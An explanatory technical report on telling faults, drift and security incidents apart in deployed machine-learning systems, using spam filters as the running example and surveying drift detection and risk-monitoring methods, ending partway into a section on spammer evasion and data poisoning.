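# Finding the cause when a deployed AI system's behaviour changes, and telling faults and drift from security incidents

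## What can change in a deployed AI system

A deployed AI system is a trained model in live use, together with the data feeds, software and machines it depends on. Banks use such systems to flag fraud, and mail providers use them to stop spam. Operators test a system before release, but the test covers only one period and one set of conditions, and conditions later change. A behaviour change is a lasting difference in the system's outputs or performance compared with a stated reference period, whatever the cause.

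When machine-learning systems fail, they usually keep producing answers, but worse ones, whereas ordinary software often crashes or shows an error message. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners from banks, online shops and technology firms. They found that teams easily notice when their data shift but struggle to tell a technical failure from a harmless change.

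### One curve, five explanations

A spam filter's accuracy, the share of messages it correctly sorts into spam or legitimate mail, might fall from 90% to 70% over several weeks. At least five different causes could explain this drop.

1. New kinds of legitimate mail arrive. Legitimate mail varies a good deal from place to place: *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift* (2020) took its legitimate messages from two public collections, one built on the mail of the energy company Enron and the other mostly on a university server.
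2. Users change their minds about what spam is. Microsoft's Hotmail found that 75% of the mail its customers reported as spam came from legitimate sites where they had signed up, as The Register (2011) reported.
3. A feature feed breaks. A feature is one measured trait of a message, such as the reputation of the sender's address. In November 2025 Cloudflare (2025), a company that carries and protects web traffic, lost access for a while to a source of address reputations, and its email product became less accurate at detecting spam.
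4. The operator ships a faulty model update. From 25 April 2025 a machine-learning model in Exchange Online, Microsoft's business mail service, marked mail from Gmail accounts as spam, according to BornCity's *Exchange Online* (2025).
5. Spammers work together to get past the filter. Fawcett, in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, lists their tricks: stray punctuation inside words, invisible code in the middle of a phrase, padding with ordinary English words.

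Measuring missed spam and false alarms separately helps to narrow down the cause of a drop in accuracy, but may not identify it. Missed spam should rise if spammers have adapted, if users now count newsletters as spam, or if the reputation feed is missing. False alarms should rise if the filter is receiving unfamiliar kinds of legitimate mail or if an update made it too strict. But an update can also make the filter too lax, and a broken feed can increase either kind of error. During the same outage, some of Cloudflare's machines gave every web request a bot score of zero, so customers who block bots would have turned away large numbers of real visitors.

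The split between missed spam and blocked legitimate messages matters more for judging the damage. Fawcett assumes, for illustration, that blocking a legitimate message does about ten times as much damage as letting a spam message through. On that assumption, 200 extra errors in every 1,000 messages do 200 units of damage if they are all missed spam and 2,000 if they are all blocked legitimate messages, but the accuracy curve looks the same in both cases.

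### Where a cause can sit

*Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) divides a deployed system into its environment, the data pipeline, the software that serves the model, and the application that acts on its predictions. Systems built on language models need a finer division, and seven layers cover most cases.

The outside world can change in ways the operator can't control. In 2002 many unprotected mail machines came online in Asia, mainly in Korea and China, and mail servers around the world received a surge of spam. In April 2003 one advertising campaign for playing cards flooded inboxes and then subsided. Users are a separate layer because they both supply the mail and judge whether it is spam. The spam filter's decisions also affect what users can report, because they don't complain about messages that never reach them.

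Data feeds carry features to the model. They were the most common source of trouble in the focus groups, where participants in six of seven sessions described data integrity problems. One team discovered after a few months that a filtering step in its pipeline had been discarding a quarter of its data. Retrieval sources are the documents a system looks up while it answers, such as a company's list of approved senders. Editing that list can change the system's verdicts even if nobody has changed the model.

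The model weights are the numbers that training produced, and they change when the operator installs a new version. The harness around the model consists of the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to a language model), memory handling, tools and default settings. A spam filter's harness may consist only of the score above which a message goes to the junk folder, and changing that threshold changes the results just as retraining does.

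Finally, the hardware and software that serve the model can change. Practitioners surveyed in *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) reported misconfigured cloud infrastructure and problems enabling graphics processors among the causes of trouble. Google's *Incident affecting Gmail* (2026) traces nearly five hours of failing spam checks on 24 January 2026 to a brief error in one backend component. The software then retried so often that it overloaded the checking systems. Google's explanation involves no attacker and no change in the mail.

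The cause of a symptom is often in a different layer from the symptom itself. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* (2026) describes the symptom as usually several steps downstream of the root cause. One focus-group team spent two weeks on a rise in false positives before tracing it to a configuration change in the intake of source data.

### Three kinds of shift, in symbols

Write X for the features of a message and Y for the right answer, spam or legitimate. P(X,Y) is the probability of meeting a given message together with a given answer, and it splits in two equivalent ways:

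P(X,Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

Drift is change over time in the data a system receives or in the relation between inputs and correct answers. The standard kinds of drift differ in which probability distribution changes. The bar in P(Y|X) means "given", so for a spam filter P(Y|X) is the probability that a message with features X is spam.

- Covariate shift: P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. The users' firm opens an office in Lisbon, Portuguese invoices pour in, and an invoice is as legitimate as it ever was.
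- Label shift: P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same. Spam grows from a third of all mail to nine-tenths, but each spam message looks like the old ones.
- Concept shift: P(Y|X) changes. Users who once read a shop's newsletter now report the identical newsletter as spam.

Label shift alone can produce almost all of the fall in the example. Fawcett reports a month of mail in which the daily share of spam ranged from 32% to 90%. Suppose that every day a filter catches two-thirds of the spam and wrongly stops 1% of the legitimate mail. Its accuracy would be about 89% on the day with the least spam (0.32 × 0.667 + 0.68 × 0.99) and about 70% on the day with the most (0.90 × 0.667 + 0.10 × 0.99). An operator who tracks the two error rates separately would see no change in either.

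Label shift is also the easiest of the three to correct. *Shift Happens* (2021) describes how to adjust predictions using Bayes' theorem, by multiplying the predicted probability of each class by its new frequency divided by its old one, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one. For example, if spam rises from 32% to 90% of the mail, a message that the filter rated 50% likely to be spam is adjusted to 95%. Concept shift has no similarly simple correction, because the relation between features and answers has changed in an unknown way. Covariate shift leaves the right answers unchanged, but a trained filter only approximates them, and may do so poorly for mail that was rare in its training data.

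Real cases seldom involve only one kind of shift. *A Systematic Study of Online Class Imbalance Learning with Concept Drift* (2017) uses spam to illustrate two kinds: spammers who disguise their messages may change P(X|Y), while users who relabel ordinary mail change P(Y|X). The disguise can also change P(Y|X), because everyday words become weaker evidence of honest mail once spammers pad their messages with them. Label shift is also called "prior probability shift" or "prevalence shift". Some authors use "concept shift" only where P(X) or P(Y) stays fixed, but this report does not impose that condition.

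None of these symbols covers a broken feed, because they describe the mail itself, while the filter works from the pipeline's record of it. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses X* for the recorded features and P(X*|X) for the process that turns true values into recorded ones. Its example is a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded activity falls if listeners lose interest, but it can fall in the same way if the software fails to match some listeners to their listening records and fills the gaps with zeros, even though the listeners are as loyal as before. Similarly, losing a reputation feed changes P(X*|X) for a spam filter even though the senders have not changed.

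### Faults, attacks and incidents

The symbols say nothing about whether anyone did wrong. That takes a second vocabulary.

- A fault is an unintended error in data feeds, code, configuration or hardware.
- A regression is a loss of quality that the operator's own change to the system brings in.
- An attack is a deliberate, unauthorised act that changes a system's behaviour or exploits it.
- A malfunction is harmful or unintended behaviour that needs no compromise of the system's security.
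- A security incident is an event that, without lawful authority, harms or imminently threatens a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability (roughly, its secrecy, its soundness and its being there to use); official wordings differ.
- A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone has.

More than one of these terms can apply to the same event. Cloudflare's outage began with the company's own change to database permissions, which makes it a regression, and the change filled a data file with duplicate rows, which is a fault. One cause can also lead to another. Between 5 and 12 February 2026, Exchange Online quarantined legitimate mail as phishing. Microsoft's *EX1227432* (2026) identifies the preliminary root cause as an updated rule on web links, meant to catch more sophisticated spam and phishing. Pressure from spammers therefore contributed to the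 regression, although no spammer had touched the legitimate messages that were quarantined.

Anyone investigating the falling curve therefore has to ask separately whether behaviour changed, what caused the change, and whether it is a security matter.

A drop in measured accuracy doesn't always mean that the system's behaviour changed, because the record of correct answers can also be faulty. If a mail program starts logging deleted messages as spam reports, for example, the spam filter's measured accuracy drops even though it sorts mail as well as before. To find the cause, an operator needs records from inside the system, especially of what changed and when. Practitioners in the focus groups often had these records, but one explained that nobody on his team automatically matched the configuration versions they tracked against sudden shifts in the data. To identify a security incident, the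 operator needs to know who acted, with what permission and for what purpose, which accuracy measurements don't show. Steady accuracy doesn't rule out an incident either, because an intruder can copy a model or its data without affecting its predictions.

### What a wrong cause costs

Each explanation of the spam filter's decline calls for its own response.

| What happened | What changed | Response |
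|---|---|---|
| New kinds of legitimate mail | P(X) | Retrain with examples of the new mail |
| Users changed their minds | P(Y\|X) | Retrain on fresh verdicts and discard outdated ones |
| Broken feature feed | P(X*\|X) | Repair the feed and leave the model alone |
| Faulty model update | The model weights | Roll back to the previous version |
| Spammers working together | P(X\|Y), on purpose | Contain: block the senders, keep the evidence, then retrain |

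The wrong response can cause further harm. If the operator retrains while the reputation feed is down, the new model learns to work without reputation data, and it may be wrong again once the feed returns. A rollback doesn't help if users have changed their minds. Retraining during an attack is even riskier, because the attackers may have written some of the training mail. Once the operator knows the cause, the fix can be quick and routine. Digitpatrox reported that Microsoft ended the 2025 Gmail episode by reverting to the previous working model.

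Leest and colleagues measured part of this in their 2026 paper, using the subscriber model. They simulated a real fall in listening, a failure that zeroed the activity data for a random half of the rows, and both at once. Two methods then estimated the model's current F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms, without access to the new outcomes. Importance weighting, which assumes that the population changed, was off by 0.01 when listening had fallen and by 0.16 when the data had failed. Optimal transport, which here assumes that only the recording changed, was off by 0.05 under the data failure and by 0.41 under the real change. Assuming that performance had not moved gave errors of 0.09 for the data failure and 0.12 for the real change, so each method did worse than assuming no change when it assumed the wrong cause. Both methods also did worse than assuming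 no change when the two changes happened at once. The faults were artificial and this comparison used a single dataset, so the sizes of the errors may not carry over to other systems, but the reason for them is general, because a method that assumes the wrong cause estimates performance under a change that did not happen.

On 18 November 2025, a faulty file caused a Cloudflare outage that engineers first suspected was a huge denial-of-service attack, a flood of traffic meant to overwhelm the network. The file fed a machine-learning model that scores web traffic for bots. It grew past a fixed limit of 200 features, against about 60 in normal use, and crashed the software that routes customers' traffic. The system regenerated the file every five minutes, sometimes correctly, so the network kept recovering and failing again, which is unusual for an internal error. The company's status page,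 which runs on separate infrastructure, also went down by coincidence. The engineers' early measures included traffic manipulation and account limits. Errors first reached customers at 11:28. By 13:37 the team was confident that the file was the trigger, and at 14:30 an earlier copy of it restored most of the service. Cloudflare does not estimate how much of those three hours its engineers spent on the suspected attack.

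## Detecting drift: from control charts to tests without labels

Factories had to spot small, lasting changes long before anyone deployed an AI system. In the 1920s Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories began plotting production measurements against an upper and a lower limit, commonly three standard deviations (a measure of how widely figures scatter) from the average. Engineers looked for a specific cause when a point fell outside the limits and otherwise put the variation down to chance.

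Shewhart's chart judges each point separately. That works for large, abrupt shifts, but it throws away information about the recent past, according to the University of the Aegean's *SPC slides 7*, course notes on statistical process control. A small but persistent shift shows up much sooner if the evidence accumulates. E. S. Page, a statistician at Cambridge, published a chart that does this in 1954. His cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of how far measurements exceed their target:

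C_i = max(0, C_{i−1} + x_i − T − K)

Here x_i is the newest measurement, T is the target and K is an allowance for ordinary scatter. Good days lower the total, but never below zero. The chart signals a change when the total passes a limit H.

Suppose a spam filter normally gets 10% of messages wrong, with a day-to-day standard deviation of one percentage point, and the error rate rises to 11.5%. A Shewhart chart with its limit at 13% catches this only on a day when chance adds at least another 1.5 points, which takes about 15 days on average. A CUSUM with K at 0.75 points and H at 5 points grows by about 0.75 points a day at the new error rate, so it signals after about a week. If the daily figures follow a normal distribution and nothing changes, the CUSUM gives a false alarm about once in 25 years, compared with about once in two years for the Shewhart chart.

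A running total also accumulates any mistake in the target. If the operator based the 10% target on an unusually good month and the filter had always got 11% wrong, the total would climb by 0.25 points a day on average and signal a change within two or three weeks. Operators of machine-learning systems seldom know the true error rate and usually estimate it from a test set, so an alarm may mean only that the estimate was poor.

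### Watching the error rate

In 2004 Gama and colleagues applied limits like Shewhart's to classifiers that process a stream of cases. Their Drift Detection Method tracks p, the share of cases the model has got wrong so far, and its standard deviation s, which after i cases is √(p(1−p)/i). While the data stay stable, p should fall or level off and s should shrink. The method therefore stores the values p_min and s_min from the moment when p + s was lowest, and compares later values with them:

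- Warning: p + s reaches p_min + 2·s_min.
- Alarm: p + s reaches p_min + 3·s_min.

A model with a 10% error rate over 900 cases has s = √(0.1 × 0.9 / 900) = 0.01. If that is its lowest point, the warning level is 12% and the alarm level is 13%. The system stores incoming cases from the warning onwards and, if the alarm follows, trains a new model on them.

Because p averages over every case since the start, the method reacts more slowly after a long stable period. If the error rate doubles to 20% right after those 900 cases, the warning comes after about 100 more cases and the alarm after about 230. If it doubles after 9,000 cases instead, the alarm comes after about 610 more, even though the longer record makes the limits tighter.

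Bifet and Gavaldà addressed this in 2007 with ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing. ADWIN keeps a window of recent results and tries every way of cutting it into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance would explain, it discards the older part. The window therefore grows while conditions are stable and shrinks after a change, and nobody has to choose its length in advance. For parts of n₀ and n₁ cases, the basic version cuts when the averages differ by more than

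ε = √( ln(4n/δ) / 2m ), where n = n₀ + n₁ and 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

If δ, the accepted rate of false cuts, is 5%, two parts of 1,000 cases each must differ by about 11 percentage points to trigger a cut, and two parts of 10,000 each by about 4. Because δ applies to each step separately, false cuts can still build up over a long deployment.

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) cites a benchmark of more than 2,700 experimental configurations in which no single detector performed best for every type and speed of drift.

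### When the answers come late or never

To track errors, an operator needs prompt access to the correct answer for each case, called its label, but labels often arrive late. As Solozobov notes, a bank learns that a card payment was fraudulent only days or weeks later, when the customer reports it. Insurance claims take months to years to resolve, and some clinical outcomes take years.

Until the labels arrive, the operator can still compare what the model receives and produces now with what it received and produced in the reference period. Financial firms most often do this with the population stability index, or PSI. They sort both periods' values into the same bins, such as ranges of the model's score, and compute

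PSI = Σ (q_b − p_b) · ln(q_b / p_b)

where p_b is the share of reference cases in bin b and q_b is the share of recent cases. Suppose a spam filter used to give 60% of messages a low score, 30% a middling one and 10% a high one. If the split moves to 50, 30 and 20, the PSI is 0.09. If it moves to 40, 30 and 30, the PSI is 0.30. By convention, a value above 0.2 counts as a significant shift, but Solozobov points out that this threshold has no theoretical grounding and no known error rate. It is least reliable for small samples. With ten bins and 100 cases in each period, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.18 and pushes it past 0.2 roughly a third of the time.

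The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test takes sample size into account and needs no bins. For each value, it compares the share of reference cases at or below that value with the share of recent cases. Its statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. If 60% of last month's messages scored below 0.3 and only 50% of this month's do, the statistic is at least 0.10. The test also gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both samples came from the same distribution. Operators commonly treat a p-value below 5% as significant.

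That test handles one number at a time, so it can miss a change in how features combine. Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares whole cases. It uses a kernel, a function that scores how similar two cases are, and computes

MMD² = (average similarity within the old sample) + (average similarity within the new sample) − 2 × (average similarity between the samples)

If cases within each sample have an average similarity of 0.8 but cases from different samples only 0.5, the result is 0.8 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.6. If the samples come from the same distribution, the result is close to zero. To judge whether a value is unusually large, the operator shuffles the cases between the two samples many times and checks how often the shuffled data give a value at least as large. Researchers have since applied the same kind of test to text from language-model APIs. Large samples require a lot of computation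 because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the sample size.

Testing the model's own output scores takes less computation than testing its inputs. An image or an email may have thousands of features, but a classifier reduces it to one probability per class. Lipton and colleagues showed in 2018 that this reduction loses nothing needed to detect label shift, provided that the model's pattern of errors still lets one recover the mix of classes from its answers. The distribution of outputs then changes exactly when the mix of classes does.

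Output scores can also be used to estimate accuracy. If a filter is 90% sure about each of 1,000 messages and its probabilities are well calibrated, about 900 of those answers should be right. The open-source tool NannyML uses this reasoning in a method called confidence-based performance estimation. But drift can destroy calibration. If users start to treat a newsletter as spam, the filter's scores don't change, so the estimate stays at 90%. Solozobov notes that such estimates are typically too high under concept shift.

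### What "Failing Loudly" tested

By the late 2010s many such tests existed, but practitioners had little evidence about which worked on complex data such as images. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared a wide range of them on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of objects and animals). They altered the test sets in known ways by adding noise, rotating and shifting pictures, removing examples of one class, and combining some of these changes. They varied the strength of the change, applied it to 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images, and gave the detectors between 10 and 10,000 test images. Each detector used a 5% significance level, and the results are averages over five random splits of the data.

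Most detectors first compressed the images and then ran a statistical test. To limit false alarms when testing several numbers at once, Rabanser and colleagues divided the 5% threshold by the number of tests, a method called the Bonferroni correction. With ten class probabilities, they reported a shift only if at least one had a p-value below 0.5%. Another detector used a second model, called a domain classifier, trained to tell old images from new ones, and reported a shift if that model did better than guessing.

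| What the detector examined | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's class probabilities, Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels, Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Images compressed by an untrained network, MMD | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Domain classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Each figure is the share of simulated shifts that a detector caught. The model's own class probabilities worked best overall, even for shifts not covered by the label-shift theory behind their use, which is convenient for operators because they already have those probabilities. Separate tests with the Bonferroni correction performed about as well as MMD, which surprised the researchers.

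The averages hide wide differences between kinds of shift. Using class probabilities, the detector caught strong noise in 63% of trials with 100 images and in all of them with 10,000. It caught weak noise in only 10% of trials even with 10,000 images, little better than the 5% false-alarm level. It caught a label shift, created by removing examples of one class, in 7% of trials with 200 images and 70% with 10,000. An operator can therefore conclude little from a test that finds no shift without knowing how small a shift it could have caught at that sample size.

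The domain classifier was slow to detect shifts, but it helped to show what had changed. Rabanser and colleagues ranked the images by how confidently the classifier assigned them to the new sample, then looked at the top of the list. The tests unexpectedly reported a shift between MNIST's training and test images, which its creators had supposedly split at random, and many of the most distinctive images were sixes. The training sixes leaned slightly to the right, while the test sixes were more open and centred. A direct comparison of the two sets of sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the corrected threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The difference did not harm the digit classifier.

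To separate harmful shifts from harmless ones, the researchers proposed labelling only the cases that the domain classifier ranked as most typical of the new data, then measuring the model's accuracy on those. In their experiments, this took roughly 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than labelling the full sample. However, these cases are the least like the old data, so the model may do worse on them than on live data as a whole. The method also needs someone who can supply correct labels.

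The study is still a useful reference for how these tests behave, but it used image classifiers and mostly artificial shifts. Rabanser and colleagues didn't present the method as a defence against deliberate attacks, and they left continuous monitoring of live data as an open problem.

### Significant but harmless

The MNIST sixes illustrate a general problem with significance tests. The more data a test has, the smaller the difference it can detect, and a busy AI system produces a lot of data. For two samples of n cases each, the 5% threshold of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is about 1.36 × √(2/n).

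| Cases in each sample | Gap that counts as significant |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.061 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0019 |

With a million messages in each sample, the test raises an alarm if the share of messages below some score changes by about 0.19 percentage points. The earlier spam filter catches two-thirds of spam and wrongly stops 1% of legitimate mail. If spam rises from 50% to 50.5% of all messages, the share sent to the junk folder rises by 0.33 points, well above the threshold, but accuracy falls by only 0.16 points, from 82.8% to 82.7%. With 1,000 messages in each sample, the change at the same cut-off would reach the test's higher threshold only if spam rose to about 59% of messages, which would lower accuracy by about three points.

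An operator can avoid some of these alarms by setting a minimum size for the gap as well as a significance level. But the size of a shift doesn't measure harm either. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, give an example with two well-separated classes, where the share of one class falls from 70% to 30%. Any reasonable test would detect a change this large, yet a model that separates the classes well keeps working. Label shift can even improve accuracy, as it does for the spam filter when spam becomes rarer.

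Repeated testing adds false alarms. The 5% error rate of an ordinary test holds for one test at a sample size chosen in advance, but a monitoring system tests again every hour or day. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated this with 1,000 random sequences whose true average never changed. As data came in, they kept recomputing a standard lower confidence bound designed to be wrong 10% of the time. At any single point its error rate was about right, but the share of sequences in which it had been wrong at least once soon exceeded 10%. An operator can compensate by using a stricter threshold for every new test, but successive tests share most of their data, so this correction is stricter than necessary and delays real alarms.

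### Alarms for harm only

Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a test for both problems. It monitors the model's risk, which is its average loss on a measure the operator chooses, rather than changes in the data themselves. If the loss is one for a wrong answer and zero for a right one, the risk is the error rate. The operator also sets a tolerance, which is the largest acceptable increase in risk. The test then works in four steps.

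1. On labelled data from the reference period, compute an upper confidence bound U on the original risk.
2. As labelled cases arrive from live use, compute a lower confidence bound L on the current risk and keep updating it.
3. Raise an alarm if L exceeds U plus the tolerance.
4. Otherwise, continue for as long as the system runs.

The bound L comes from a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold at once with a stated probability, however often anyone looks at them. If the risk never rises beyond the tolerance, the probability that the test ever raises a false alarm is at most δ. The operator splits δ between the two bounds, usually equally. The guarantee assumes nothing about the form of the shift, but it requires a loss with a fixed maximum and independent live cases.

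In one simulation, the researchers used 1,000 labelled reference cases, which put U about 2.5 points above the measured error rate, and a tolerance of 5 points. For a filter with a measured error rate of 10%, the alarm level would be 17.5%. To trigger the alarm, the live error rate must be higher still, because its lower bound has to pass that level. More reference data or tighter statistical bounds would narrow the margin. Hoeffding's inequality, a classic formula that doesn't account for how much the losses vary, adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), or about 4.3 points for 1,000 cases when δ is 2.5%.

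They also tested the method on corrupted MNIST images, using a small neural network trained on clean digits and a tolerance of 10 points. Of the corruptions they show, only shifting the digit sideways or up and down was consistently harmful, though it looks the mildest to a person. On CIFAR-10, they added three levels of fog to the images and monitored a model that outputs a set of possible answers. Only the thickest fog consistently lowered the share of sets containing the right answer by more than the tolerated 5 points. A test that detects any shift could not rank these changes by harm.

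When the data drift gradually, the version of the test that remains valid tracks the average risk since monitoring began. As with the Drift Detection Method, a long period of good performance then delays the alarm. After 10,000 cases at a 10% error rate, a rise to 20% would need another 30,000 cases to bring the average up to 17.5%, even with no statistical uncertainty. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every time point and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. This weakens the guarantee, because false alarms now happen eventually, with an average of at least 1/δ observations between them. With δ at 5%, the guaranteed average is only 20 observations, so the operator needs a much smaller δ. A later paper, *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023), applies another detection scheme to the same problem and shows that the expected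 delay shrinks as the harm grows.

All of these methods need labels, because a loss compares a prediction with the correct answer. The labels may come late, in batches, or for only some of the cases, but the test can't update until they arrive. If fraud labels take 60 days to arrive, the monitor's result is valid but describes the model's performance two months ago.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the number of labels needed. In their method a second model, which might be a large language model, supplies synthetic labels for a large number of unlabelled cases. A few true labels then correct its bias. In the simplest version, the estimated risk is

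(risk on unlabelled cases, by synthetic labels) + (risk on labelled cases, by true labels) − (risk on the same labelled cases, by synthetic labels)

Suppose a filter's error rate on 10,000 unlabelled messages is 8% when estimated from synthetic labels. On 200 messages that people have checked, the true error rate is 14%, but the estimate from synthetic labels is 9%. The synthetic labels seem to understate the error rate by about 5 points, so adding 5 points to the 8% gives a corrected estimate of 13%. Good synthetic labels make this estimate less noisy than one from the 200 messages alone, so the monitor can raise an alarm sooner. The limit on false alarms holds even if the synthetic labels are poor, because the correction removes their bias on average.

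That limit depends on the checked cases being a random sample of current ones. Labels that arrive without being requested often aren't a random sample, because customers notice some frauds sooner than others, and the people who press the spam button may not be typical users. Methods that use no true labels avoid this sampling problem, but Zhang and colleagues note that these methods rely on assumptions about the model's calibration that are hard to check.

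### Watching the model's reasons

Operators without labels can instead monitor how the model uses its features. A feature attribution measures how much each feature pushed a prediction up or down. Mougan Navarro's doctoral thesis at the University of Southampton, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), compares the attributions for new data with those for the training data and calls a difference between them an explanation shift. It relies mainly on Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features by averaging each one's contribution over all the orders in which they could be added.

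A simple scoring model shows why testing attributions might work better than testing the inputs. If the score is a weighted sum of independent features, each feature's attribution is its weight times its distance from its average. If a spam filter gives no weight to message length and messages grow longer, a test on the inputs raises an alarm, but neither the attributions nor the filter's behaviour changes. Attributions can also reveal changes that cancel out in the score, as may happen when senders' reputations worsen while messages contain fewer links.

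Mougan Navarro reports that in experiments on synthetic and real data, explanation shift was a more sensitive indicator of changed model behaviour than measures of distribution shift. It also helps locate a change by showing which features are involved. The changes it detects aren't necessarily harmful, though, and it can't detect every harmful change, because attributions depend only on the inputs and the model. If users relabel a newsletter whose content and volume stay the same, the attributions don't change.

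### How far proxies go while labels are late

In a single-author preprint from April 2026, Solozobov measured the effect this blind spot can have. The data were a public set of 590,540 online payments over 182 days, 3.5% of them fraudulent. Solozobov trained a simple fraud model on the first 30 days, divided the rest into five 30-day windows, and monitored three proxies, which are signals that stand in for accuracy while labels are missing: the distribution of the model's scores, the distributions of 52 features, and the model's uncertainty.

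He made three kinds of artificial change, each stronger in every later window. The first added random noise to three features. The second added noise and flipped some fraud labels. The third left the features alone and relabelled a growing share of fraudulent payments as legitimate, which changes both P(Y|X) and P(Y). The table shows how often the proxies reacted, alongside the model's F1 score in the last window, measured against the labels.

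| Change | Windows in which the proxies reacted | F1 in the last window |
|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 0.142 |
| Noise in three features | 5 of 5 | 0.123 |
| Noise and flipped labels | 5 of 5 | 0.041 |
| Relabelled fraud, features untouched | 0 of 5 | 0.008 |

The proxies missed the most damaging change and reacted every time to the least damaging one, the noise. In the first window, F1 was 0.179 with the noise and 0.178 without it, yet the measure of feature drift had already reached its worst possible value. An operator who retrained the model at that alarm would have been responding to a harmless shift.

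The zero in the last row was certain in advance, because all three proxies depend only on the features and the fixed model, and neither changed. The experiment shows how much damage can go undetected, but not how often such changes happen in practice. Real fraudsters who change their methods may leave some trace in the features, though those who imitate ordinary customers well enough would leave little.

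The perfect detection rates in the other two rows also call for caution. Solozobov counted a reaction when his combined index fell at least 0.05 below its value in a run of the same window without the artificial change, but a real operator has no second run to compare with. The index also fell from 0.75 to 0.29 over the five windows when he made no change, so an operator would have to separate the effect of drift from this steep decline.

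That decline comes partly from the design of the index, which rates from 0 to 1 how far the available evidence still supports decisions about the model. Half of its weight goes to how recent the latest labels are and how many have arrived. In a separate simulation without drift, the index fell below 0.5, which Solozobov treats as insufficient evidence, after about 32 days without labels. That figure depends on how quickly he assumed old labels lose their value, so it isn't a general limit on how long a firm can go without labels. A slower-changing field such as credit scoring would call for a slower rate of loss.

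Solozobov lists four further kinds of proxy that he didn't test: disagreement between models, signs from daily operations such as complaints and manual reviews, projections from the labels that arrive early, and approximate labels from other sources. Several could reveal a concept shift because they contain some information about the correct answers. For example, complaints may rise when the filter stops newsletters that users want, even if the mail looks the same as before. But they are slow and noisy, and a change of policy or season can affect them too.

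He concludes that operators need regular checks against true outcomes, at intervals shorter than the longest gap they can tolerate. These checks can be small. If the error rate is 10%, 900 randomly chosen and correctly labelled cases are enough to estimate it to within about two percentage points, with 95% confidence. A mail provider could collect that many in a month by having people check 30 messages a day. A lender can't do this, because no reviewer can tell today whether a new borrower will repay.

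## Drift caused by an adversary, from spam filters to 2026

Spammers study a filter and rewrite their messages until they get through, so deploying the filter helps to cause the drift that follows. The tests in the previous section don't account for this, because they treat changes in the data as independent of the model. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues modelled a classifier's decay as an opponent's move in a game. They argued that learners designed for concept drift don't solve the problem, because those learners allow the data to change over time but not in response to the classifier.

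The filter in their game is a naive Bayes classifier. It gives each word a weight according to how much more often the word appears in spam than in legitimate mail, and stops a message if the weights add up to more than a threshold. The spammer can add or replace words at a cost and earns a fixed reward for every spam message that gets through. The spammer does best by making the cheapest changes that bring the total down to the threshold, or no changes if they would cost more than the reward. Suppose the reward is 20, and each added word costs 1 and lowers the total by 0.5 points. A message 3 points over the threshold needs six extra words, which cost 6, so the spammer adds them. A message more than 10 points over would need more than 20 words, so the spammer sends it unchanged.

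Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages sent to a linguistics mailing list. The ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages before the spammer made any changes.

| What the spammer could do | Spam missed by the ordinary filter | Spam missed by the adversary-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| Add up to 20 words | 481 of 481 | 93 |
| Add words of up to 200 characters in total | 477 | 94 |
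| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

In the first case the ordinary filter no longer caught any spam, but its accuracy fell only from about 97% to 83% because most of the mail was legitimate. For each message, the adversary-aware filter worked out which spam messages the spammer would have turned into it, and added up their probabilities. This recovered almost all the lost performance when the spammer added words, but less when the spammer used synonyms.

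These results rest on the strong assumption that each side knows the other's costs and the spammer knows the filter exactly. Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* (2005) called perfect knowledge of the classifier unrealistic and studied how an attacker could learn enough about a filter to attack it by reverse engineering it.

Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for many rounds, with the spammer adding words. The filter learned to treat the added words as signs of spam, so the spammer switched to others. The filter then stopped associating the first set with spam, and the spammer went back to it. The filter's performance kept alternating between two levels without settling. An operator who saw only the performance curve might mistake this for a seasonal pattern.

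### Gmail's false reports and Tay's replies

The spammer in that game uses evasion, which means attacking a finished model through its inputs. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that nobody had tampered with the training data. Such tampering is called poisoning, and filters that learn from their users' mail are vulnerable to it. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes filter useless.

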